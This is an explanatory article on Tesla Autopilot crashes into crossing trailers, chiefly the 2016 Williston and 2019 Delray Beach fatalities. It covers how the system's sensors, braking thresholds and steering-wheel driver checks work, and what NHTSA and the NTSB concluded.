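# Tesla Autopilot crashes into crossing trailers and stationary emergency vehicles

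## How Autopilot works and who investigates its crashes

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that Tesla released in October 2015. It holds a set speed, keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead and steers the car along its lane, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Since then other Teslas on Autopilot have hit crossing trailers, parked fire trucks and police cars, often when an attentive driver would have had seconds to react. These crashes need explaining because the same system handled a great deal of ordinary highway driving without trouble.

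Autopilot has two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) holds the speed the driver chose and slows for a slower vehicle in the same lane. Autosteer keeps the car between the lane markings. A driver can use TACC by itself but cannot turn on Autosteer without it. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), a report from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, uses "Autopilot" to mean both functions operating together.

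Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable system. It also drives on city streets but still requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to the news sites Electrek (2026) and CBT News, so buyers there must subscribe to FSD to get automatic steering. FSD was still on sale at $99 a month in October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

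### Level 2 and the driver's job

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). TACC alone is Level 1, since it controls speed but not steering. TACC with Autosteer is Level 2, because the car steers and controls its speed continuously while a human supervises. According to SAE's chart of the levels, which appears in SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022), the person supervising is driving even with feet off the pedals, and "must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety".

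A Level 3 car has to prompt the driver to take over, but a Level 2 car may not. If the software misses a truck, probably no alarm will sound, because the alarm depends on detecting the truck. The driver has to notice both the truck and that the car is not slowing for it, and waiting to see whether the car will brake leaves less time to stop.

The levels describe what the driver and the system should each do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". Classifying Autopilot as Level 2 therefore assigns duties to the driver but doesn't establish whether people can carry them out for hours at a time. The regulator, NHTSA, expects the manufacturer to help drivers do so. It wrote in 2024 that a Level 2 system needs checks on driver engagement that suit both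 its design and what drivers expect of it.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions the manufacturer designed it for, including road type, lane markings, weather, light, and speed range. For early Autopilot, Tesla's owner's manual specified highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps, without crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the federal accident investigator's report on the Williston crash, distinguishes hard constraints, which the software enforces, from soft ones, which are only instructions to the driver. The hard constraints included a latched seat belt, without which Autopilot would not start, and a 45 mph cap on cruise speed wherever the car could not detect a speed limit. Road type was a soft constraint, so a driver could use Autopilot on almost any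 road with adequate lane markings.

### From sensor to brake

Autopilot runs a loop many times a second, starting with the sensors. Cameras record the scene. Some cars also have a radar unit in the nose, which measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects its signal. Some have ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects close to the body.

Software then turns these measurements into a list of objects, such as two lane lines, a car 200 feet ahead in this lane, and a truck in the next one. This step is called classification. If the software leaves an object off the list or files it as background, the rest of the loop runs as though the road were clear.

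A planner takes the list and computes a speed and a path. TACC holds the set speed when there is no vehicle ahead, and behind a slower vehicle it reduces motor power or applies the brakes to keep the time gap the driver selected. Autosteer computes a path along the lane from the lane markings and any vehicle in front. Actuators then steer the car and apply the motor or the brakes.

According to the NTSB, TACC on the 2015 Model S could brake at no more than 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. At a steady 0.5 g, a car traveling at 70 mph takes about 330 feet and a little over six seconds to stop. An emergency stop from that speed on dry asphalt, at perhaps 0.9 g, takes about 180 feet.

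Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is separate from Autopilot and works whether or not Autopilot is on. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which covers the 2014 to 2016 cars, describes AEB's three parts in the order they act. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a predicted crash. Dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. SAE does not count any of this as driving automation, because AEB intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

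AEB is a last resort, and SAE Update reported that it reduces front-to-rear crashes by about half. It rarely has to act in ordinary situations. When NHTSA drove a 2015 Model S and a Mercedes at target vehicles on a test track, cruise control alone generally braked enough to avoid a rear-end collision. But AEB on these Teslas used the same camera and radar as TACC, so it was likely to miss any object that TACC missed, which was when the driver most needed a backup.

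US law does not yet require AEB on new cars. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022, and a 2024 federal rule set a deadline of September 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that NHTSA proposed in late November 2026 to move the rule's deadline to September 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected.

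### Three generations of hardware

Teslas built from late 2014 to October 2016 had one forward camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors. The camera fed Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends. This hardware supported TACC, Autosteer, lane changes on the driver's signal, forward collision warning and AEB.

In October 2016 Tesla began fitting its cars with eight cameras around the body. It kept the radar and ran its own vision software on an Nvidia computer, which it replaced in 2019 with a computer it designed itself. The first of the 2016 cars lacked Autosteer and AEB until software updates added them some months later. Later updates added automatic lane changes and exits along a navigation route and, on cars with the 2019 computer, FSD.

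In May 2021 Tesla began building cars without radar, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y in North America. The camera-only system, Tesla Vision, supports TACC, Autosteer, AEB and FSD, but has no second kind of sensor to use when glare or fog obscures the cameras' view. Cars of every generation are still in use, and Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot* noted that existing owners keep the features they bought.

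### Why the brakes have a threshold

Emergency braking can produce a false positive, where the car brakes for a hazard that is not there, such as a shadow or an overhead sign, or a false negative, where it fails to brake for a real hazard. Sensor data are never conclusive, so the software computes something like a score for the likelihood of a collision, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold that engineers have set.

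Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a long distance a fleet of cars meets 10 real obstacles that call for emergency braking and 10,000 harmless scenes that look a little like one. With a high threshold for braking, the cars brake for 6 of the obstacles and 1 harmless scene. If engineers lower the threshold, the cars brake for 9 of the obstacles and 100 harmless scenes. The lower threshold catches 3 more obstacles but adds 99 sudden stops on an open road, some of which may cause crashes when the driver behind cannot stop in time. Of every 109 emergency stops, 100 are now mistakes, so many drivers would switch the feature off.

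The right braking threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from a false stop, braking is worthwhile at collision probability *p* when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, so the threshold is F / (F + M). If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false stop, the car should brake at a probability of about 1 percent. But a Level 2 car has a driver who should catch most of the misses. If the driver catches 95 in 100, the expected harm from a miss falls to 5 times F and the threshold rises to about 17 percent. The driver can't prevent false stops in the same way, because the car is already braking by the time the driver can respond. Tesla may never have done this textbook calculation in this form, but it shows how relying on an attentive driver can justify braking less readily, and why a design that does so performs badly when the driver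 has stopped watching.

Manufacturers leaned towards avoiding false positives. NHTSA found that the classification software in both the Tesla and the Mercedes was designed to prevent them. In 2011, an NHTSA-sponsored test programme had reported that unwanted activations were one reason not to expect emergency braking for crossing traffic soon.

As a further safeguard against false alarms, Tesla's early AEB braked only when camera and radar both detected the object. If each sensor alone gives a false alarm in 1 harmless scene out of 100, and their errors are independent, both do so together in only 1 out of 10,000. Under the same assumption, two sensors that each catch 95 percent of obstacles jointly catch about 90 percent. The joint rate is lower for any kind of object that one sensor regularly misses, because the car then doesn't brake however clearly the other sensor detects it. Stationary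 objects are a known weak point for radar, because software discounts echoes that could equally come from signs and bridges.

Better sensors or better classification can reduce both kinds of error at once. Moving the threshold only exchanges one for the other.

### Steering-wheel torque as a stand-in for attention

Autopilot relies on the driver, so the car needs to check that the driver is there. Tesla originally did this by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the weight of resting hands was enough to register. If the car went long enough without detecting torque or other activity, such as use of the turn signal, it displayed a message to hold the wheel. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a stronger one 10 seconds after that. After another five seconds without a response, the car gradually slowed in its lane.

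The NTSB found that with the software of May 2016, the wait before the first message ranged from one to five minutes above 45 mph, and that at lower speeds on a straight road the message never came. A car at 70 mph travels almost six miles in five minutes. In September 2016 Tesla cut the wait above 45 mph to two minutes on the roads it preferred for Autopilot, or three minutes when the car was following another vehicle. It also added a lockout that disabled Autopilot for drivers who received too many warnings.

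Even with shorter intervals, the sensor only checks for hands on the wheel, while supervising a car depends mostly on the eyes. A driver reading a phone can pass the check by resting a hand on the wheel, while one watching the road closely with both hands in their lap will fail it. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement and cited research showing that people do badly at tasks that require passive vigilance. A camera aimed at the driver measures attention more directly. Cadillac's Super Cruise used one in the 2018 model year to track head position with infrared light, and Tesla began using its cabin camera for driver monitoring in 2021.

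Researchers reported in SAE Update that drivers initiate the vast majority of handovers from Level 2 systems, which suggests that drivers recognise many situations the systems manage badly. The researchers also found that drivers choose higher speeds when using these systems.

### NHTSA, NTSB and the crash reports

No US agency approves a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. Manufacturers design and test new systems and decide when to sell them, so officials tend to investigate after crashes.

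The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. In a defect investigation, it looks for patterns across many crashes to decide whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Under a 1975 appeals court decision, *United States v. General Motors*, a risk that arises from an owner's misuse can count as a defect if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, so a driver's inattention does not by itself clear the manufacturer.

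Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, with finding the probable causes of transport accidents. It usually investigates one crash at a time, in great detail. It makes recommendations to agencies and companies but cannot compel anyone to follow them. It does not assign blame or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

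A NHTSA defect investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency collects complaints, crash data and information from the manufacturer. The agency then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, in which it studies the crashes more closely and tests the vehicles. If the evidence points to a defect, the manufacturer will usually file a recall itself, and NHTSA can order one if it refuses. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. The largest Autopilot case went through every stage. NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022, Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, and in April 2024 the agency closed the analysis and opened a recall query. Closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists, as NHTSA stated when it closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017.

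Before 2021, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash reports, and these varied by manufacturer. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use at some point within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The report is due five days after the company learns of the crash. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver took over, or the system shut off, just before the impact.

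These reports are better for spotting problems than for comparing manufacturers. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to call. NHTSA does not require figures for miles driven, so the counts are not crash rates. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. An outsider would want all three to work out why a car failed to brake. One commenter proposed dropping Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA declined in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), because Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

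## Williston, Florida, 2016: a trailer crossing the highway

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was traveling east on US Highway 27A, about five miles west of Williston, with Autopilot on and its cruise speed set to 74 mph. A tractor-trailer coming the other way turned left across the highway in front of it. The car did not brake and ran under the middle of the trailer, whose frame tore off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man traveling alone. The car then continued for about 900 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. Its airbags opened only when it hit the pole, more than eight seconds after it hit the trailer, because passing under the trailer had slowed the car by only about 10 mph.

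In most frontal crashes, the bumper and crumple zone absorb the impact. In this crash, the hood went under the trailer, and the windshield pillars hit its frame. The NTSB found that the front headrests were at least 3.5 inches higher than the trailer's lower edge. US rules did not require side guards on trailers. The NTSB doubted that guards would have saved the driver, since researchers typically test them at 35 mph, less than half the Tesla's speed.

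### The truck's left turn

US-27A has two lanes in each direction, a median about 60 feet wide and a speed limit of 65 mph. Side roads and driveways join it directly, so it is not the type of limited-access road that Tesla's manual specified for Autosteer. The truck was turning into one of these side roads through a gap in the median that had no traffic light. The NTSB found that the junction met none of the criteria for one. Coming from the west, the Tesla crossed a low crest and then had a straight, slightly downhill run to the junction with nothing blocking the view. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high and behind the car.

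The Tesla had the right of way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. He declined to speak to the NTSB but gave two differing accounts in interviews for NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a reconstruction of the crash by a specialist contractor. In the first, he said he had not seen the Tesla. In the second, he said he had stopped in the median, let another vehicle pass and started his turn before he noticed the Tesla coming over the crest, and that he thought he had time to finish. The truck's engine computer might have shown whether he stopped, but moving the truck the next day made the data unavailable. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine from the level whether he was impaired.

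The timing fits his second account. A loaded truck accelerates from a standstill at about 0.11 g. NHTSA's investigators calculated that at that rate it would need at least 6.3 seconds to get from the median to the point of impact. The Tesla needed 6.8 seconds to get there from the crest of the hill. So if the truck did stop, it started moving at about the time the Tesla came into view.

### Thirty-seven minutes on Autopilot

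The Tesla's driver had finished a job in Cedar Key and was driving to another in North Carolina. The trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. Most of what investigators know about it comes from a memory card in the car that logged speed, steering angle, pedal positions and the state of each system. Only Tesla had the software to read the card, so the NTSB relied on the company to retrieve and interpret the data. The NTSB later concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

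The first road, State Road 24, had two lanes and no center divider. Autopilot's software classed it as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" because that road had a divider, and allowed up to 90 mph there. But traffic can still cross a divided highway. The manual's own criterion, access by ramps only, would have excluded US-27A. The car already had map data on road types, which Tesla used to cap the speed but not to prevent Autopilot from running on roads outside its operational design domain.

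During the 37 minutes, the car detected torque on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed the message to hold the wheel on seven occasions, six of which led to the first chime and none to the louder second chime. The driver most likely waited for a warning, touched the wheel for a few seconds and let go again. Each touch was enough to clear the warning. The longest period between alerts in which the car detected no hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

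About six minutes before the crash, he took over to turn onto US-27A in Bronson and then switched Autopilot back on. He set the cruise speed to 65 mph once he reached the divided road and raised it three times over the next three minutes. The last increase, to 74 mph, came 112 seconds before the crash and was his last recorded action. In the final ten seconds, the car's speed stayed within 1 mph of 74, the steering wheel turned less than a degree either way, and he did not touch the brake.

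The reason he was not watching the road is unknown. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. The phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination. Some people alleged that he had been watching a film. NHTSA's investigators found a laptop mount on the front passenger seat and a laptop that fitted it, but no discs and no sign of the portable DVD player mentioned in news stories. They reached no conclusion about whether he had been watching a film.

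### How long the driver had

Estimates of how long the driver could have seen the truck differ because investigators measured different things. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), a presentation by a NHTSA crash investigator, describes a visibility study with a similar truck and car at the site. The times in the table below are the distances from that study, and two from other investigations, divided by the Tesla's speed.

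| What was measured | Distance | Time at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the truck comes into view (Herrera) | 1,417 ft | 13.1 s |
| Truck driver's sight line to an oncoming car (NTSB) | 1,132 ft | 10.4 s |
| Whole truck in view (Herrera) | 961 ft | 8.9 s |
| Crest of the hill to the junction (NHTSA) | 740 ft | 6.8 s |

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report from its Office of Defects Investigation, estimated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before the crash. A car at 74 mph (33 meters per second) covers about 230 meters (760 feet) in that time.

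If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice the truck and press the brake pedal, the car travels 50 meters before it starts to slow. Braking at 0.7 g, which is firm but less than a car can manage on dry asphalt, it needs another v²/2a, or about 80 meters, to stop, for a total of 130 meters. On these assumptions, the driver could have looked away for the first three seconds and still stopped just short of the trailer. A slow reaction of 2.5 seconds, without the time spent looking away, raises the total to about 163 meters, which still leaves a wide margin.

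The truck was in the Tesla's path for only part of those seven seconds. The car struck the trailer about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, after the truck had moved about 72 feet from the median. If the truck accelerated as NHTSA's investigators assumed, its front entered the Tesla's path about two and a half seconds before the impact, when the car was about 270 feet away. A driver who reacted only then would still have hit the trailer, probably at more than 50 mph.

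On the same assumptions, the driver did not need to stop. The rest of the trailer would have cleared the car's path a little over a second after impact, and braking at a quarter of g starting five seconds before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by about a second and a half. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a driver who saw the truck start to turn could have avoided the crash with the kind of braking that TACC routinely applies behind a slower car. To do the same, software would have had to recognize a truck in the median and predict that it was about to cross.

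### Why nothing braked

The NTSB found no sign in the data that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control therefore held the car's speed, and neither forward collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated, although the driver had left both switched on.

AEB braked only when the camera and the radar agreed, and each had difficulty with the trailer for a different reason. The camera had trouble with the trailer's shape. From behind, cars and trucks both look like a roughly upright rectangle with two lights, wheels at the bottom corners and a shadow on the road. The side of a 53-foot trailer is a long blank panel with a gap beneath it. The Tesla's classifier was trained on the rears of vehicles, so it would not necessarily score that panel as a vehicle.

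The radar's speed reading could not distinguish the crossing trailer from a fixed object. If a Tesla at 74 mph comes up behind a car doing 60, the gap closes at 14 mph, which shows that the car is moving. A trailer crossing at a right angle is moving neither toward the Tesla nor away from it, so the gap closes at the full 74 mph, as it would for a road sign or a bridge. Software that discounts fixed objects to avoid false alarms is likely to discount the trailer too.

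In footnote 8 of its closing report, NHTSA said that the side of a tractor trailer would not be a "true" target in the camera system's dataset. It also said that the radar system was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the trailer was not. By this account, the system was not built to recognize a crossing trailer and worked as its engineers intended.

Tesla at first gave a different explanation. Its blog post of June 30, 2016, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". Glare can't have been the problem, since the sun was behind the car and a witness told the NTSB that it had not bothered him. NHTSA's investigators noted that the sun would have lit up whatever lay ahead of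 the Tesla. A pale trailer against a pale sky would still give a camera little contrast, but no evidence shows that the driver looked at the trailer and failed to make it out.

Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* reports a more technical account that Tesla gave a few days later, and one from Mobileye, which made the camera chip. Mobileye said that AEB at the time was designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side, and that its own systems would start to detect vehicles turning across a car's path in 2018. Tesla replied that Autopilot did not rely only on recognizing vehicles. Since January 2016, it said, the car could also brake for anything that interrupted the "ground plane", the flat surface of the road ahead, if the radar return was consistent with an obstacle. According to Tesla, this function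 failed at Williston because the trailer's side was high and white and its radar signature looked much like that of an overhead sign.

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different functions. The trailer's color and height may well explain why the general obstacle function missed it. They are not needed to explain why the vehicle classifier missed it, because a dark trailer under a grey sky would still have had the wrong shape and motion. Nobody can check this against camera images of the crash, because the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

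Even if the car had detected the trailer, it might not have braked early. Tesla owners who tested the obstacle function that week got collision warnings but no braking, and Tesla told Electrek that this was intentional and that AEB does not brake while the driver could still steer clear. A warning alone might have prevented the Williston crash if it had made the driver look up a few seconds before impact.

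### Crossing traffic before 2016

Engineers had known about the problem for years. *Objective Tests for Automatic Crash Imminent Braking (CIB) Systems* (Carpenter, Feldmann and colleagues, 2011) describes a project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007 to 2010. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and the suppliers Continental and Delphi worked together to develop standard tests for automatic braking. They picked the most harmful types of crash from national databases, fitted prototype cars with combinations of radar and cameras, and drove them at dummy targets on a track.

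The team also ran each test with a range of system settings to check whether the test could distinguish better systems from worse ones. The tests for a stopped, a slower and a braking vehicle ahead passed this check. The tests for a vehicle crossing straight over, and for one turning left across the car's path, were labeled "not validated" because no combination of sensors and settings responded reliably. In the straight crossing test, according to a passage that NHTSA quoted, the target "is usually recognized very late or not at all prior to impact".

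One reason was that a crossing vehicle spends little time in the sensors' field of view. Another was that software would have to predict what the other driver would do. A third was false alarms, on which the team had evidence from six weeks of driving on ordinary roads. Prototypes using radar alone reacted to overhead objects and to things beside the road on curves. Shadows on the road and reflections caused trouble for prototypes using a single camera. A system sensitive enough to brake for a vehicle that has not yet entered the lane would also tend to brake for a truck waiting in the median, and far more trucks wait than pull out. The team suggested that other technologies might suit the problem better.

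After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers whether automatic emergency braking systems had changed in how they handled vehicles crossing their path. None indicated that its systems, up to the 2016 model year, were designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

*A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes NHTSA's track tests of the two cars, which covered five situations with dummy cars as targets. Three were rear-end situations, in which the vehicle ahead was stopped, moving slowly or braking. In the other two, a vehicle turned left across the test car's path or drove straight across it. The Tesla had one radar and one camera, while the Mercedes had three radars and a pair of cameras that could measure depth.

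Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests. They did worse with cruise control off, when they relied on AEB alone. When the cars approached at 25 mph behind a dummy moving at 10 mph, the Tesla hit it in all three runs and the Mercedes in one. When a dummy ahead braked from 25 mph, the Tesla hit it in all three runs and the Mercedes in two. In one run with Autopilot on, TACC did not slow the Tesla when the dummy began to brake from 35 mph. The car then gave a warning and braked hard, but still hit the dummy. Neither car responded effectively in the crossing and left-turn tests.

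These tests were run at much lower speeds than the Williston crash, with the Tesla at 25 mph in the crossing runs that the report illustrates, and the target was an imitation car rather than a trailer. These differences make the failure more significant, because the target was not unusually high, it was closer to the kind of object the software was built to recognize, and a car needs far less room to stop at 25 mph. The Mercedes result also counts against blaming Tesla's sensors alone, since the Mercedes had two more radars and a second camera, but they made no useful difference because its software was not built to act on crossing traffic either.

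Forkenbrock and colleagues noted that the Mercedes manual stated that AEB does not react to crossing traffic. Tesla's manual said that the system was for frontal collisions, but did not specify whether that included collisions with crossing vehicles. Elsewhere it listed some situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and warned that the list was incomplete. NHTSA remarked that Tesla's information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be".

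### Version 8.0 and the strike-out rule

In July 2016, soon after the crash, Mobileye announced that it would stop supplying Tesla. Fortune (2016) reported that Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua objected to mixed messages about Autopilot, which Tesla promoted for its abilities while warning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla said that Mobileye could not keep up with changes to Tesla's products.

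On September 23, while both federal investigations were still open, Tesla sent its cars version 8.0 of their software. The update changed Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and automatic emergency braking, and it shortened the wait before the first hands-on-wheel warning at highway speeds. It also added a warning after ten minutes for cars traveling 8 to 45 mph on preferred roads.

Tesla called the update's new lockout a "three strikes and you're out" rule. After three warnings, the car switched Autosteer off and temporarily stopped the driver from turning it on again. The NTSB says in one place that the lockout lasted an hour or until the driver restarted the car, and in another that it lasted for the rest of the trip. NHTSA also says it lasted until the end of the drive, and describes the rule as a penalty for failing to respond to the visual warnings.

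The shorter wait in version 8.0 probably would not have prevented the crash by itself. The system counted use of the cruise control stalk as a sign of engagement, and the driver had last used it 112 seconds before the impact. Under version 8.0, the next warning would have come 120 seconds after that use at the earliest, at least eight seconds after the impact. The strike-out rule is more likely to have prevented the crash. The driver had received seven warnings and let six of them continue until a chime sounded, so on either agency's description of the rule he would probably have lost Autosteer well before the junction. But a driver who knew about the rule might have touched the wheel more often without looking at the road any more than before.

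The NTSB pointed to a new, stricter United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018. The rule called for a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and deactivation after a minute.

### NHTSA finds no defect

NHTSA had opened its investigation, PE16-007, on June 28, 2016. The investigation initially covered about 25,000 cars, all 2015 Model S sedans, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016). When the agency closed the case on January 19, 2017, the investigation covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. NHTSA reported finding no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot, and no incident in which either system had failed to perform as designed.

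The reasoning about AEB was that Tesla's system matched the state of the art and no company's AEB could brake for crossing traffic, so no one could have expected it to prevent the crash at Williston. This is a reasonable way to judge an emergency backup in a car that a person is driving. It is a weaker argument about Autopilot, because the Mercedes that Forkenbrock and colleagues tested would steer itself for only a few seconds at a time, while the Tesla would do so for minutes. Neither car could brake for crossing traffic, but the Tesla driver could take his hands off the wheel for longer and so had more opportunity to stop watching the road.

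NHTSA reviewed other crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or had been on within the previous 15 seconds, and found that most had developed in less than three or four seconds. It also cited a General Motors study in which most of drivers' glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, with or without automatic steering. NHTSA called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". Because foreseeable misuse can count as a defect, the agency ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had allowed for drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that the company appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk, citing the new strike-out rule in support. It also calculated that the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer.

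If the foreseeable danger is a driver who looks away for seven or ten seconds, a warning after two minutes will almost always come too late. At most, it can discourage the habit of looking away. NHTSA did not show that it did so enough, and the update had been out for less than four months when the case closed.

### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB adopted its report on September 12, 2017. It accepted most of the same facts, including that the car's systems had not identified the truck and were not designed to, and that either driver had had enough time to prevent the crash. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named the automation's operational design as a contributing factor, because the design had permitted the car driver's "prolonged disengagement from the driving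 task" and let him use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

The NTSB listed the sensors' failure to detect the trailer among its findings but not in the probable cause. Its criticisms of the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which the system could not handle, and relied on a check of the steering wheel to make sure they were watching. The system had stayed on even though the driver touched the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes.

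NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about less than their verdicts suggest. NHTSA was judging a whole fleet of cars against what the rest of the industry sold. The NTSB had to explain one death, and could call a design a contributing factor even if every competitor used the same one. The agencies did differ over driver monitoring. NHTSA thought Tesla's updated approach dealt adequately with inattention, while the NTSB concluded that the approach on the crashed car had been ineffective and that the update still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads.

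One board member, Christopher Hart, went further in a concurring statement, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart called the crash an example of automation introduced "because we can", without enough thought for the people who would use it. He wrote that few owners read the manual, and that its instruction to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited access roads" was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. He thought the name Autopilot made matters worse, because airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers may conclude that they have none. He also worried that the system's last resort, when the driver does not respond, is to stop in a traffic lane, where other vehicles could run into the car.

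The NTSB addressed two of its recommendations to six makers of Level 2 cars: Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. It asked them to build in safeguards that confine the automation to the conditions they designed it for, and to develop better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. It also asked NHTSA to devise a method of verifying the safeguards, and two industry associations to tell their members why such limits matter. The recommendation to confine the automation bears most directly on Williston. If Tesla had followed its own manual and made Autosteer available only on roads with ramps, the driver would have been steering for himself on US-27A, and the camera's trouble with trailers would have mattered much less.

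The NTSB also made three recommendations about data. The Department of Transportation should define what an automated car must record about who or what was in control, NHTSA should ensure that new cars record it in a form investigators can read, and manufacturers should report crashes along with the miles customers drive with the automation on. The NTSB reasoned that without the mileage, nobody could tell whether these systems made driving safer.

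The board also repeated two recommendations from 2013 for radio equipment that lets vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading to one another. These broadcasts could have alerted the Tesla to the truck even if its camera and radar did not detect the trailer. NHTSA had proposed a rule on such equipment in January 2017, but the rule left out heavy trucks.

None of these recommendations was binding. In 2019, near Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a divided highway that had no ramps.

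## Delray Beach, 2019, and Warrenton, 2023: the same crash on newer hardware

The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, almost half an hour before sunrise. Jeremy Banner, a 50-year-old software engineer, was driving to work in a 2018 Model 3, southbound in the right lane of US Highway 441. A tractor-trailer came out of a farm's private driveway on his right and started across the southbound lanes to turn left. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck driver slowed for the stop sign but did not stop. The car was going 69 mph, 14 over the limit, and the truck about 11 mph. Neither Banner nor the car braked or steered away. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Banner, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet before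 stopping in the median.

### Ten seconds on Autopilot

Banner had only just switched on Autopilot, whereas the Williston driver had used it for most of his trip. Banner turned on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, which quotes the NTSB's final report. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. Banner therefore seems to have let go, or at least stopped applying any force the sensor could register, about two seconds after turning on Autosteer. At 69 mph, he was then roughly 780 feet from the trailer.

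The driver got no warning to put his hands back on the wheel. Tesla told the NTSB that about eight seconds was too short to trigger one. Even the 15-second limit in the United Nations rule, which the NTSB had cited as stricter, would have been too long to help. A camera aimed at the driver might have triggered a warning in time if he was looking away from the road.

The NTSB again attributed the driver's failure to react to inattention caused by overreliance on automation. The evidence for this is weaker than at Williston, where the car had logged half an hour of hands-off driving. Banner had Autopilot on for only ten seconds, which is too short for boredom to set in. If overreliance is the right explanation, he probably already had a habit of relying on the car to watch the road as soon as he switched Autopilot on.

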